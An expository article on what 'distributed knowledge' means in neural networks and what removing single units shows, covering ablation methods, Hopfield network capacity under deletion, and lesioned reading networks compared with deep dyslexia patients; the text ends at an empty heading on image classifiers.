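# Distributed knowledge in neural networks and what happens when single units are removed

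## What it means for knowledge to be spread across units

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple computing units, which pass numbers to one another over connections of adjustable strength. Image classifiers and chatbots both work this way. A trained network often performs about as well after losing one unit as it did before. The usual explanation is that the network's knowledge is spread across many units, so no single one matters much. Researchers have tested this by removing units and recording what the network can no longer do. Some networks decline gradually, some contain single neurons tied to one person or place, and some collapse when they lose a handful of units. These results are hard to interpret, partly because "distributed" has several meanings and partly because there is more than one way to remove a unit.

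### The parts of a network

A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carries it. It adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero, to produce the unit's activation. Units form layers, each taking its input from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the examples. Afterwards the weights are fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. In an image network, the "unit" that experimenters delete is usually a feature map, a single pattern detector applied at every position in the picture. Experimenters sometimes study a weighted combination of units, called a direction, such as 0.6 times the activation of one unit plus 0.8 times that of another. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero coefficient.

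Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared channel: each component reads from it, computes something, and adds its output back. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. The feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (for "multi-layer perceptron"), work on one position at a time, and their output is a sum over neurons, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes in essence as

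y = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the input vector, kᵢ is the key vector of neuron i, vᵢ is its value vector, and σ is the nonlinear function. An MLP neuron responds according to how well the input matches its key, and adds its value vector to the output, scaled by that response. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) presents this neuron-by-neuron view alongside a competing one, in which the key is the whole pattern of activations in the layer and a single neuron is only part of that key.

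At the end, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows that, after accounting for a final rescaling step, the logits are a sum of contributions from each layer, because everything in the stream got there by addition. This lets researchers measure how much a given component adds to the logit of a given answer.

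### Local and distributed representation

*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the standard definitions. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. A hundred elements that all stand for the same grandmother, and for nothing else, would not be a distributed representation, because they meet only the first of these two conditions.

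Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares several small codes for coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible objects, and a local code needs one unit for each. A code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and represents a red square by activating "red" and "square" together. A dense code needs only four units, since four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, but then no unit means anything by itself. Both of the smaller codes are called distributed, but Olah thinks they use different and competing strategies. The eight-unit code composes independent features, while the four-unit code is an extreme case of superposition, the storage of more features than there are units. Whether a code counts as local can also depend on what is being represented. The eight-unit code is local for "red" and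 distributed for "red square", which fits the remark in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) that almost all representations have both local and distributed aspects.

In 1986, Hinton and his co-authors argued for distributed representations chiefly on the grounds of efficiency and generalisation, rather than resistance to damage. Their efficiency argument concerns units that each respond to a broad zone of a feature space, with overlapping zones. If n zones have radius r in k dimensions, the accuracy with which the active units together locate a point is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. Broader tuning therefore gives finer resolution, provided that few features are present at once. In six dimensions, for example, doubling the radius improves accuracy 32-fold. Generalisation comes from overlap between patterns. When a network learns that chimpanzees like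 onions, it changes weights that the similar pattern for gorillas also uses, so its predictions about gorillas change too.

They also limited the claim to distributed patterns within modules. Different modules would handle things as different as mental images and sentence structures. Destroying a whole module could therefore remove a faculty, even though each unit within it was expendable.

### Patterns, connections and spare copies

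The term "distributed knowledge" often covers three claims. The first is that an item is represented by a pattern of activity across many units. The second is that knowledge of the item is stored in many connections, each of which also serves other items. The third, which people often assume, is that the network is redundant, meaning that more than one component or route can produce the same output. A network can have any of these properties without the others, and deletion experiments provide different evidence about each.

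The first does not by itself make a network resistant to damage, although textbooks tend to credit it with doing so. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, following the philosopher Tim van Gelder, calls such representations "extended" and argues that losing one of many processors will not destroy what they represent. But if the four-unit code above loses one unit, only eight patterns remain for sixteen objects, so every object becomes indistinguishable from one other.

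Connection strengths persist when a network is idle. In *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, McClelland and Rogers propose that these strengths store human knowledge of objects and that patterns of activity probe it. According to the 1986 chapter, each connection helps to store many patterns, so no one can point to where a given memory is stored. Hinton and colleagues illustrated this with a small simulated network of 30 input units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. It learned to map 20 letter strings to arbitrary meanings, with 99.9% of its responses correct. They then removed single intermediate units. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and the failures were spread over several words rather than confined to one. In 83 of the 140 failures, it produced exactly the meaning of another word,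 because the meaning units pull one another towards familiar patterns.

A second experiment on a network of this kind tested the sharing of connections more directly, without deleting anything. Adding noise to the weights reduced performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. When the network was then retrained on most of the words, it also improved markedly on the words left out, although the pairings were random and had nothing in common. Hinton and colleagues called this recovery a qualitative signature of distributed representations, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

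Redundancy is separate from distribution and has to be added by design, as the chapter's own analysis shows. Its simplest word network switches on a feature of meaning only if every active intermediate unit supports it. This network is thoroughly distributed, yet one missing connection is enough to lose a feature. Lowering the threshold by one lets the network tolerate a missing connection but produces more false features. Suppose that each feature belongs to a tenth of all words, each intermediate unit serves ten words, and each word activates twenty intermediate units. The chapter's formula for the chance that a wrong feature is switched on, (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ, with p = 0.1, w = 10 and u = 20, then gives about 6 in 100,000. The lower threshold raises this to about 76 in 100,000. Bringing the rate back to where it was takes six more intermediate units per word, and these extra units are the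 redundancy.

Knowledge in a trained neural network is not necessarily distributed across its units. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem, measured how local each of its 16 hidden units was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing more local units caused larger and more specific deficits.

### How to remove a unit

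Ablating a component means removing its influence. This tests whether the network's output depends on that component. Training a separate classifier to read a piece of information off the network's activations can show only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it.

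Removing a unit means replacing its activation with another value, and there are three common choices. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on some other input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a component's output as a constant average plus a part that varies with the input, so zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the varying one. A model may rely on the average as a fixed offset, so zeroing can do damage that has little to do with what the component contributes on a particular question. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that mean ablation is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation.

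How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model and the experiment. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar effects in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five attention heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems reduced performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, while removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) correlated the drops in performance on grammar caused by the two methods. The correlation was at least 0.988 for five models whose average activations are very close to zero, but 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often are not.

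Zero ablation and resampling differ more when researchers keep a small set of components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the model's prediction survived in 33% of such cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. The 33% figure is misleading because much of what a model writes into the residual stream lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing the rest of the network also removes that effect.

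A single ablation removes one unit and restores it before removing the next. A cumulative ablation removes more and more units without restoring any, and the plot of performance against the share of units removed is the cumulative ablation curve. If the curve slopes down without a sudden drop, the network shows graceful degradation. Performance can be measured by accuracy (the share of items answered correctly) or by the probability or logit of the right answer. For running text, the measure is often perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability of the actual next token. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that some studies of image classifiers look at the worst-hit class as well as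 overall accuracy, because an average can hide a concentrated loss.

Removing enough of a network does some harm whichever parts are chosen, so a loss means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani compare removing each chosen set of components with removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types. As a stricter test, they also compare it with removing components chosen for a different task. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own attention heads and MLP blocks lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those chosen for other tasks, so these components matter but are hardly specific to that task.

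### What survival and failure can show

If a language model still answers correctly after one neuron is deleted, that does not prove its knowledge is spread across many neurons. Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 10 logits, and 1,000 neurons contribute 0.01 each. Deleting one neuron leaves a lead of 9.99, and deleting 300 leaves 7. Now suppose a single neuron contributes 5 of the 10 logits and 500 others contribute 0.01 each. Deleting that neuron halves the lead to 5, but the answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change. If there are only two candidates, the probability of the right answer falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

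A cumulative curve can also hide the difference. When a random 30% of the neurons are deleted, the lead falls to 7 in both networks, averaged over many runs. In the second network, that average combines runs where the big neuron survived, with a lead of about 8.5, and runs where it was deleted, with a lead of about 3.5. Telling the two networks apart requires measuring the loss in logits unit by unit or looking at the variation between runs.

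This sum simplifies real transformers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ablating a component removes its effect on all later layers as well as its direct contribution to the logits. Those later layers may also partly compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

Smooth accuracy curves need careful interpretation for a different reason, which is that each item is scored as either right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 neurons again add 0.01 logits each to the right answer on every item, while the rest of the network favors the rival answer by an amount that varies evenly from 0 to 10 logits across items. Each item flips from right to wrong at one particular deletion, but accuracy across all items falls in a straight line, with 30% of items flipped after 300 deletions and 60% after 600. If the rest of the network instead favors the rival by 5 logits on every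 item, accuracy stays at 100% through 499 deletions and falls to zero by the 501st, although the 1,000 neurons are exactly as before. The shape of the curve reflects how the margins vary between items at least as much as how the knowledge is laid out.

A network can fail after losing one unit even when its knowledge is spread across many. Suppose ten units, each on or off, encode a single yes-or-no fact by parity: yes if the number of active units is odd, no if it is even. If all 1,024 patterns are equally common, one unit alone carries no information about the answer, and neither do any nine together, since the tenth can still make the count odd or even. Setting any one unit to zero makes the read-out wrong whenever that unit was on, which is half the time, so the read-out is no better than a coin toss. With two units, this is the exclusive-or problem, which Hinton and colleagues cite as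 the classic case where a network must respond to combinations because the separate contributions of single units cannot settle the answer. The fact is distributed across all ten units with no redundancy. An experimenter who deleted the units one at a time would find each one indispensable and might wrongly conclude that each held the fact by itself.

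## The Hopfield network: a memory whose loss of units can be calculated

Researchers can calculate what losing units will do to a Hopfield network because its weights come from a formula rather than from gradual training. With most networks, they have to remove the units to find out. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it, such as a complete journal reference when given one author's name and a year. Other researchers had already built associative memories of this general kind, as Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. Hopfield's contribution was to treat recall as a physical system settling into a stable state.

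### Storing and recalling a pattern

The network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. A memory is a pattern of N such values. To store P patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ xᵢᵖ xⱼᵖ

where xᵢᵖ is the value of unit i in pattern p (the raised p is a label, not a power). No unit connects to itself. Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight if the two units have the same value in it, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. This is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that joint activity strengthens the connection between two cells. All P patterns therefore share every weight. Hopfield's own simulations used values of 0 and 1 and left out the factor 1/N, but he noted that the +1/−1 form stores twice as many patterns at a given accuracy.

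To recall a pattern, the network starts with its units set to a cue, such as a stored pattern with some of its values wrong. It then updates one unit at a time, in random order, until no unit changes. Each updated unit becomes +1 if its weighted input from the others is positive and −1 if it is negative.

The case of a single stored pattern shows why this works. Each unit with the right value pushes the others towards the pattern with strength 1/N, and each wrong one pushes them away equally strongly. If 28% of the cue is wrong, the net push is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 towards the pattern, and every unit ends up correct. Dehghani tested a cue with 28% errors on a network of 400 units storing 18 patterns, and it recovered the target perfectly in the run shown.

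The updating always stops. Hopfield defined an energy, −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, where the s values are the units' current states, and showed that each change of a unit lowers it. The network has finitely many states, so the energy cannot keep falling. However, the network may stop in a state that is not a stored memory. Hopfield stored 5 patterns in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored memory or its mirror image, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

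### One update after deletion

Suppose the units show pattern 1 correctly, and a random fraction f of them then goes silent. Each remaining unit receives input from about (1 − f)N others. Each of these inputs contributes 1/N toward the unit's correct state through the part of the weights that comes from pattern 1, so together they give a signal of 1 − f.

The other patterns interfere. Between them they contribute about P(1 − f)N further terms, each equal to +1/N or −1/N, and for random patterns the signs behave like coin tosses. An exercise sheet from the Swiss university EPFL (2018) treats the same sum in an undamaged network as a random walk. The variance of a random walk is the number of steps times the square of the step size, here P(1 − f)/N. Dividing the signal by the square root of this variance gives

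(1 − f) / √(P(1 − f)/N) = √((1 − f)N/P)

A unit takes the wrong value when the interference opposes the signal and is larger than it. Because the interference is a sum of many small terms, its distribution is close to a bell curve, and the chance of an error is the area of the curve's tail beyond the size of the signal.

With N = 1,000 and P = 50, the ratio of signal to interference in the intact network is √20, or about 4.5, and a unit is wrong after one update with a probability of about 0.0004%. With half the units gone, the ratio is 3.2 and the error 0.08%. With 80% gone, the ratio is 2 and the error 2.3%. Deletion removes interference along with signal, and since interference grows only as the square root of the number of inputs, losing half of them divides the ratio by 1.4 rather than 2. In a fully connected network with random patterns, the effect depends on how many units are lost,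 not on which ones. The psychologist Karl Lashley had reached a similar conclusion from damaging the brains of rats.

Hopfield found a similar result for the loss of connections. When he kept only one of the two directions of each connection, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of √2. He concluded from the same analysis that the system fails in a "soft" fashion as more connections fail.

These error rates assume that all surviving units start with the right values. If a fraction q of them starts wrong, the signal is multiplied by a further factor of 1 − 2q while the interference stays unchanged. With a fifth of the cue wrong, the error rate after one update is about 0.4% in the intact network, 2.9% with half the units gone and 11.5% with 80% gone. Fewer units therefore have to be removed before errors become noticeable when the cue is poor.

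### Where the gentle decline ends

Actual recall takes many updates, and a unit that takes the wrong value early pushes other units toward wrong values. Dehghani explains that the one-update calculation misses this feedback because it treats the interference as independent of the network's current state. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out the full theory a few years after Hopfield's paper. They found that, in large networks, stable states close to the stored patterns exist only up to about 0.138 patterns per unit.

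The same limit applies to a damaged network. The weights among the surviving units are those the formula would give a smaller network storing the shortened patterns, multiplied by 1 − f. Because this factor is positive, it never changes the sign of a total, so it never changes an update. Deleting 500 of 1,000 units therefore leaves a network that behaves just like one built with 500 units. Fifty patterns need at least 50/0.138, or about 362 units. With fewer, repeated updating should carry the network away from the memory even if it starts there.

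| Units deleted | Units left | Patterns per remaining unit | Wrong after one update | Wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 638 | 362 | 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 800 | 200 | 0.25 | 2.3% | recall fails |

The last column comes from solving the equations Dehghani gives for very large networks. Just before the limit, the network still settles into a state in which more than 98% of the remaining units are right, so there is little warning that a few more deletions will remove that state altogether. The 2.3% for a network that has lost 80% of its units describes only the first step away from the memory, so it can understate the damage.

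In a network of 1,000 units, the drop will be less abrupt than the theory suggests, because the transition is more gradual in small networks. In Hopfield's 100-unit network, memories were almost always stable when 5 patterns were stored. When 15 were stored, about half settled into states with fewer than 5 errors, and the rest moved to something quite different. An average over all 15 would show a moderate loss of accuracy, although most memories were either nearly intact or lost.

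How many units the network can lose depends on how many patterns it stores. A network of 1,000 units storing 130 patterns needs about 942 units, so it should fail after losing around 60. The network storing 50 patterns can lose more than 600, although knowledge is equally distributed in both. Spare capacity protects the network with fewer patterns, and this is the same redundancy that Hinton and colleagues had to add extra intermediate units to get.

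### How firm the limit is

Later work has supported the figure of 0.138. The original theory gave 0.137906, and later corrections raised it only to about 0.138186, which would not change the figure of 362 units. *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory* (Stojnic, 2024) obtains the same two values by a different mathematical method. By then, mathematicians had rigorously proved a weaker result, that the network works up to at least 0.113 patterns per unit. In the limit of large networks, this guarantees recall of the 50 patterns down to about 442 units. Hopfield's own estimate of about 0.15 supports the figure only loosely, because it came from networks of 30 and 100 units with values of 0 and 1, which have more interference.

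The limit also depends on what counts as remembering. Stojnic's stricter definition requires an energy barrier all around the pattern, which lowers the limit to 0.1295 patterns per unit, so the example network would need about 386 units left. If every unit has to be right, a network can hold only about N/(2 ln N) patterns, and the example network would fail after losing roughly 350 units instead of 638. This last figure is rough because the formula is meant for very large N.

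All of these figures assume that the patterns are random and independent, that +1 and −1 are equally common, and that updates have no added randomness. Real memories, however, resemble each other. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 units, along with an eighth that was similar to one of them. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 units, both were usually stable, but when they differed in 10, they often merged. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, calculated the limit for a more regular kind of similarity, in which the network stores several noisy examples of each underlying pattern and has to recover the original. That limit depends on the number of examples and how noisy they are, so the figure of 362 would not apply to such data.

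A further assumption is that every unit connects to every other. Rodrigues, Barbosa and Costa (2018), in *On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack*, simulated networks of 800 units with only some of the connections present. In one type, a few hubs had far more connections than the rest, and removing the hubs first did more harm than removing units at random.

They also found that removing units did less harm than removing the same number of connections at random. Their explanation is that a missing unit mainly affects its own element of the pattern. The signal-to-interference ratio is consistent with this finding. Deleting half the units of a fully connected network removes three quarters of its connections but leaves each surviving unit with half its inputs, whereas removing three quarters of the connections at random leaves each unit with only a quarter.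 In the example with 50 patterns, the error after one update would be 1.3% after removing the connections at random, compared with 0.08% after deleting the units.

### One memory per hidden unit

The same kind of recall can also work in a network that stores each memory in its own hidden unit. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) describes a network with two groups of units. The feature units hold the pattern, as before. The hidden units, which the paper also calls memory neurons, connect only to the feature units, and the weights of each hidden unit are one stored pattern. Each hidden unit measures how well the current state matches its pattern, applies a function to the result, and sends the output back along the same weights. Each feature unit then adds up what it receives and takes the sign of the sum.

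If the hidden units react quickly and their output is proportional to the match, this network reduces to Hopfield's original one, with the same stable states and the same limit on stored memories. An output function that grows more steeply gives more weight to the best match and allows many more memories, though never more than there are hidden units. Krotov and Hopfield had already shown, in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), that a single update of such a memory is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Each memory supplies one hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which are much like the key and value of an MLP neuron in a transformer.

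Deleting one hidden unit removes its pattern from the sum and leaves the other patterns unchanged. In the proportional version, with 1,000 feature units and 50 hidden units, this erases one memory and makes the other 49 slightly easier to recall, because removing a source of interference raises their ratio of signal to interference from 4.47 to 4.52. Deleting feature units from the same network produces the gradual decline and collapse calculated above. Hopfield's network is robust because it stores each memory across many connections and has capacity to spare. Its ability to recall a memory from a partial cue cannot explain the robustness, because that computation is the same in both layouts.

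Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, call storing one memory per unit "grandmother-like" and propose a network that distributes each memory's representation across hidden units. With 50 hidden units, the network stored 60,000 images of handwritten digits as 57,913 distinct stable states. In theory, with enough feature units, every on-off combination of the hidden units can be stable, which gives the network its very large capacity.

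The same property should make this network vulnerable to losing hidden units, even though its representation is distributed. Deleting a unit makes memories that differed only in that unit identical, as with the four-unit code for coloured shapes. The other hidden units cannot restore the lost value because they barely influence one another in this regime.

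## Damaged reading and meaning networks, compared with patients

A Hopfield network recalls an item by settling into a stable state. Networks that learn from examples can also acquire such states. Around 1990, researchers began to damage networks of this kind and compare their mistakes with those of people with brain injuries. The mistakes give some clue to how a network stored what it lost, whereas a score shows only how much it lost.

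Much of this work concerned deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Its defining symptom is the semantic error, in which the patient sees RIVER and says "ocean". Nearly all these patients also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". Most earlier explanations had to assume damage in several places to account for both kinds of error, as Plaut and Shallice (1993) point out in *Deep dyslexia*.

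### A network that reads for meaning

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spellings. The words came from five categories of eight: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. They wrote a list of 68 features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms", and gave each feature its own unit. A typical word had about 15 of these features.

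The 28 letter units sent signals to 40 intermediate units, which sent signals to the meaning units. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, and some meaning units exchanged signals with one another. The network had about 3,300 connections between layers, a random quarter of those possible. Because of the clean-up loop, the pattern of meaning kept changing after the letters arrived, so the network ran for seven steps on each word. After about 1,000 passes through the list, it had learned every word.

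Hinton and Shallice then removed random units from a layer, removed random connections between two layers, or added noise to the weights. They repeated each type of lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time. An output counted as a response if its cosine with some word's meaning was above 0.8 (identical patterns have a cosine of 1) and at least 0.05 higher than with any other word's meaning; otherwise it counted as an omission. They called an error visual if the response shared at least one letter with the word presented, and semantic if both words belonged to the same category.

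| Type of error | Example from a patient | Equivalent in the network | Share of all word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual only | SCANDAL → "sandals" | CAT → "cot" | 30% |
| Semantic only | RIVER → "ocean" | CAT → "dog" | 12% |
| Both | SHIRT → "skirt" | CAT → "rat" | 6% |
| Neither | | CAT → "mug" | 52% |

The last column gives the mix of errors expected from random guessing, which is about 57 purely visual, 23 purely semantic and 12 mixed errors for every 100 unrelated ones. Almost every type of lesion produced more of all three than random guessing would. The exception was removing the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the damage the network withstood best.

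Some errors will be mixed, both visual and semantic, by coincidence, because some visual errors will fall in the same category as the correct word and some semantic errors will share a letter with it. With 100 purely visual and 100 purely semantic errors, coincidence would add about 78 mixed ones. For all but one type of lesion, the network made more mixed errors than this calculation predicts, and two of the patients whom Plaut and Shallice discuss show a similar excess.

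### Two kinds of error from one lesion

Hinton and Shallice explain the errors using attractors, the stable patterns that the meaning units move towards. Each word's meaning is an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin of attraction. Networks have difficulty turning very similar inputs into very different outputs, so CAT and COT first produce fairly similar patterns of meaning. As long as these two patterns lie in different basins, the loop still pulls each one to the correct meaning, CAT to the animal and COT to the bed.

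Damage to the loop moves the boundaries between basins. The starting pattern for CAT may then lie in the basin of COT, so the network makes a visual error even though its letter units are intact. The pattern may also end up in the basin of DOG, since words with similar meanings have neighbouring attractors. Damage closer to the letters moves the starting pattern instead of the boundaries, with much the same result, although early damage produced relatively more visual errors and late damage more semantic ones.

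Plaut and Shallice tested this explanation by building networks with other architectures and training one with a different learning procedure. The networks showed the same general pattern of errors as long as attractors still operated after the point of damage. They also added a network that turned meanings into pronunciations, so the result no longer depended on the cosine rule. A single lesion could then produce a two-step error, like that of the patient who read SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony".

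Healthy readers also make both semantic and visual errors when the printed words are degraded. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that a network of this kind makes both types of error when its input is degraded and when it is damaged. The mixture of errors is therefore better evidence of how the network settles than of which part is missing.

A damaged network can still retain knowledge of a word's meaning when it gives no response, which is called an omission. With all connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units removed, the network named 40% of the words correctly and gave no response to the rest. In 91.7% of these omissions, its output was still closest to the average meaning of the right category, against 20% by chance. In 87.5%, it was closer to the right word than to the other seven in that category, against 12.5% by chance. Much less knowledge survived damage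 near the letters. After the loss of 30% of the connections from the letter units, the figure for categories was 48.3% and the figure for words was 49.0%.

One lesion, which removed connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, left the network right on 75% of foods but on no more than 34% of any other category. The same lesion had no such effect on a second version of the network, trained from different random starting weights. Without that comparison, an experimenter might infer that the network stored foods separately.

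The comparison with patients has weak points. Three patients make semantic errors in reading aloud but few or no visual errors, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which damage almost anywhere produces both. The network has no direct route from letters to sounds, because the researchers assume that the patients have lost theirs. With only 40 words, more than a third of all pairs count as visually similar. Plaut and Shallice found a mix of error types with stricter measures too, but they concede that they chose the meaning features more for computational convenience than on evidence. The main results also average over lesions that left the network moderately accurate, as a patient might be, and heavier damage produced a larger share of unrelated errors.

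### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words such as TABLE more easily than abstract ones such as JUSTICE. To model this, Plaut and Shallice trained a network on both kinds of word and gave the concrete words more active features of meaning. The clean-up loop helps more with words that have many features, because the correct features can restore missing ones. Abstract words have fewer features, so they depend more on the direct pathway from the letters.

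Damaging the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Abstract words also drew a higher proportion of visual errors, and the wrong answers tended to be more concrete than the words shown, as they are in patients. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway instead impaired concrete words more. Only one known patient, CAV, read abstract words better than concrete ones.

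Concrete and abstract words use the same units and connections in this network, though they rely on them to different degrees. Opposite impairments like these therefore do not necessarily mean that the two kinds of word are stored separately. The simulation does not establish that concrete words have richer meanings in people, because Plaut and Shallice built that difference into the word list.

### Recovery of words that were not retrained

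Retraining a damaged network also tests how it stores items. Hinton and colleagues describe a small word network that Hinton had built with Terrence Sejnowski. After noise had disturbed its weights, retraining it on some of the words also improved its performance on the words left out. A later re-implementation, *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, set a random half of the weights to zero instead. Retraining on 18 of the 20 words partly restored the other two.

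In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network with 10 input units, 100 intermediate units and 10 output units on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns. They then disturbed the network by teaching it five new pairs, without deleting anything, and retrained it on 50 of the old ones. During the first few passes of retraining, the other 50 old pairs improved very nearly as much as the retrained ones. This held even when they retrained only 10 of the 100.

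A network with a single output unit, which simply adds up its weighted inputs, is enough to explain why. Let a and b be the input patterns of two items, and let g be the errors that random damage has added to the weights. The output for the first item is then wrong by g · a, and the output for the second by g · b. Retraining slightly on the first item changes the weights by

−ε(g · a)a

where ε is a small step size. This changes the output for the second item by −ε(g · a)(a · b). If the two patterns overlap, so that a · b is positive, the two errors tend to have the same sign, and correcting one also reduces the other.

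For patterns of equal length, retraining one item reduces the other's squared error, on average, by a fraction of its own improvement equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two patterns. Long random patterns of zeros and ones are about 60 degrees apart, so the second item improves on average by about a quarter as much as the first. But in about a third of cases, retraining one item makes the other slightly worse.

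The gains to other items add up when many items are retrained together. If retraining on one item improves that item by 1 and every other item by ¼, retraining on 50 items improves each unretrained item by 50 × ¼ = 12.5 and each retrained item by 1 + 49 × ¼ = 13.25. The unretrained items therefore improve 94% as much as the retrained ones. With only 10 retrained items, they improve 77% as much. These figures apply to the first small step of retraining in a much simpler network than Hinton and Plaut's, but they make the size of the effect less surprising.

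If each item had its own weights, a · b would be zero and retraining one item would not affect another. But a · b can also be close to zero for distributed patterns, which makes the transfer between two items small. Hinton and Plaut note that this happens in large networks when input values average zero. A lack of recovery therefore does not rule out distributed storage. Recovery does not quite prove distributed storage either, because if damage had lowered every output by the same amount, retraining a few items could correct a shared threshold and help all the others, even if the network stored each item separately.

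Stone and Jupp (2007) prove in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery follows from distributed storage in neural network models. They also describe it in people, for whom relearning some words of a forgotten language appears to bring back others.

### Damage on one side or both

The experiments above scattered damage at random within a layer or set of connections. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013), in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, compared damage confined to one half of a network with the same amount spread over both halves. They wanted to explain why people who lose tissue from the front of one temporal lobe usually still understand words and pictures well, while people with semantic dementia, which damages both sides, often do not.

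The network learned the names, descriptions and visual features of 48 objects. Its two pools of hidden units represented the two sides of the brain, with 90% of the possible connections within each pool but only 10% between the pools. The researchers trained ten such networks and then removed connections into and out of the hidden units. They matched the total damage, so removing 25% of the connections in each pool was compared with removing 50% in one pool. They then tested whether the network could name an object from its visual features and match a name to one of eight objects.

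Two-sided damage impaired both tasks much more than one-sided damage did. Without retraining, the F statistic for the difference was 264 for matching and 278 for naming, where a value near 1 would suggest no effect. Losing even an entire pool had a relatively small effect, especially after some retraining.

Schapiro and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler network in which signals travel only forwards. They measure how closely the hidden pattern produced by an object's name matches the one produced by its picture. In each pool, the match falls in proportion to the connections lost, but so does the pool's influence on the overall match. If both pools matched perfectly before the damage, and fractions L and R of their connections remain, the overall match is

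(L² + R²) / (L + R)

| Connections removed overall | Match after two-sided damage | Match after one-sided damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When only one pool is damaged, the match falls and then recovers as the damage worsens, because a badly damaged pool contributes too little to disturb the intact one. A match of 1.00 does not guarantee perfect performance, which also depends on how well the network separates an object from similar ones under noise.

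The result was different when Schapiro and colleagues removed whole units. In the forward-only network, it made no reliable difference whether the units came from one pool or both. A unit that loses some of its connections can keep sending a distorted signal, whereas a deleted unit sends nothing. In a network with feedback connections, deleting units from both pools was again worse than deleting them from one, because each deletion mainly deprived other units in the same pool of input. The researchers used 400 hidden units for this test instead of 64 because, they explain, knowledge in smaller networks is often spread unevenly, and losing one unit can do large damage specific to that network.

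The patient data fit the model only roughly. Patients with one-sided damage scored at or near normal on comprehension tests, but those who had undergone surgery for epilepsy took two to three times as long as older healthy people even on simple tasks. Patients are difficult to match by how much tissue they have lost, and the groups had different diseases. The model also reproduced patients' greater difficulty with naming after left-sided damage, but only because the researchers had given the left pool more connections to the verbal units.

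## Image classifiers: are the selective units the important ones?

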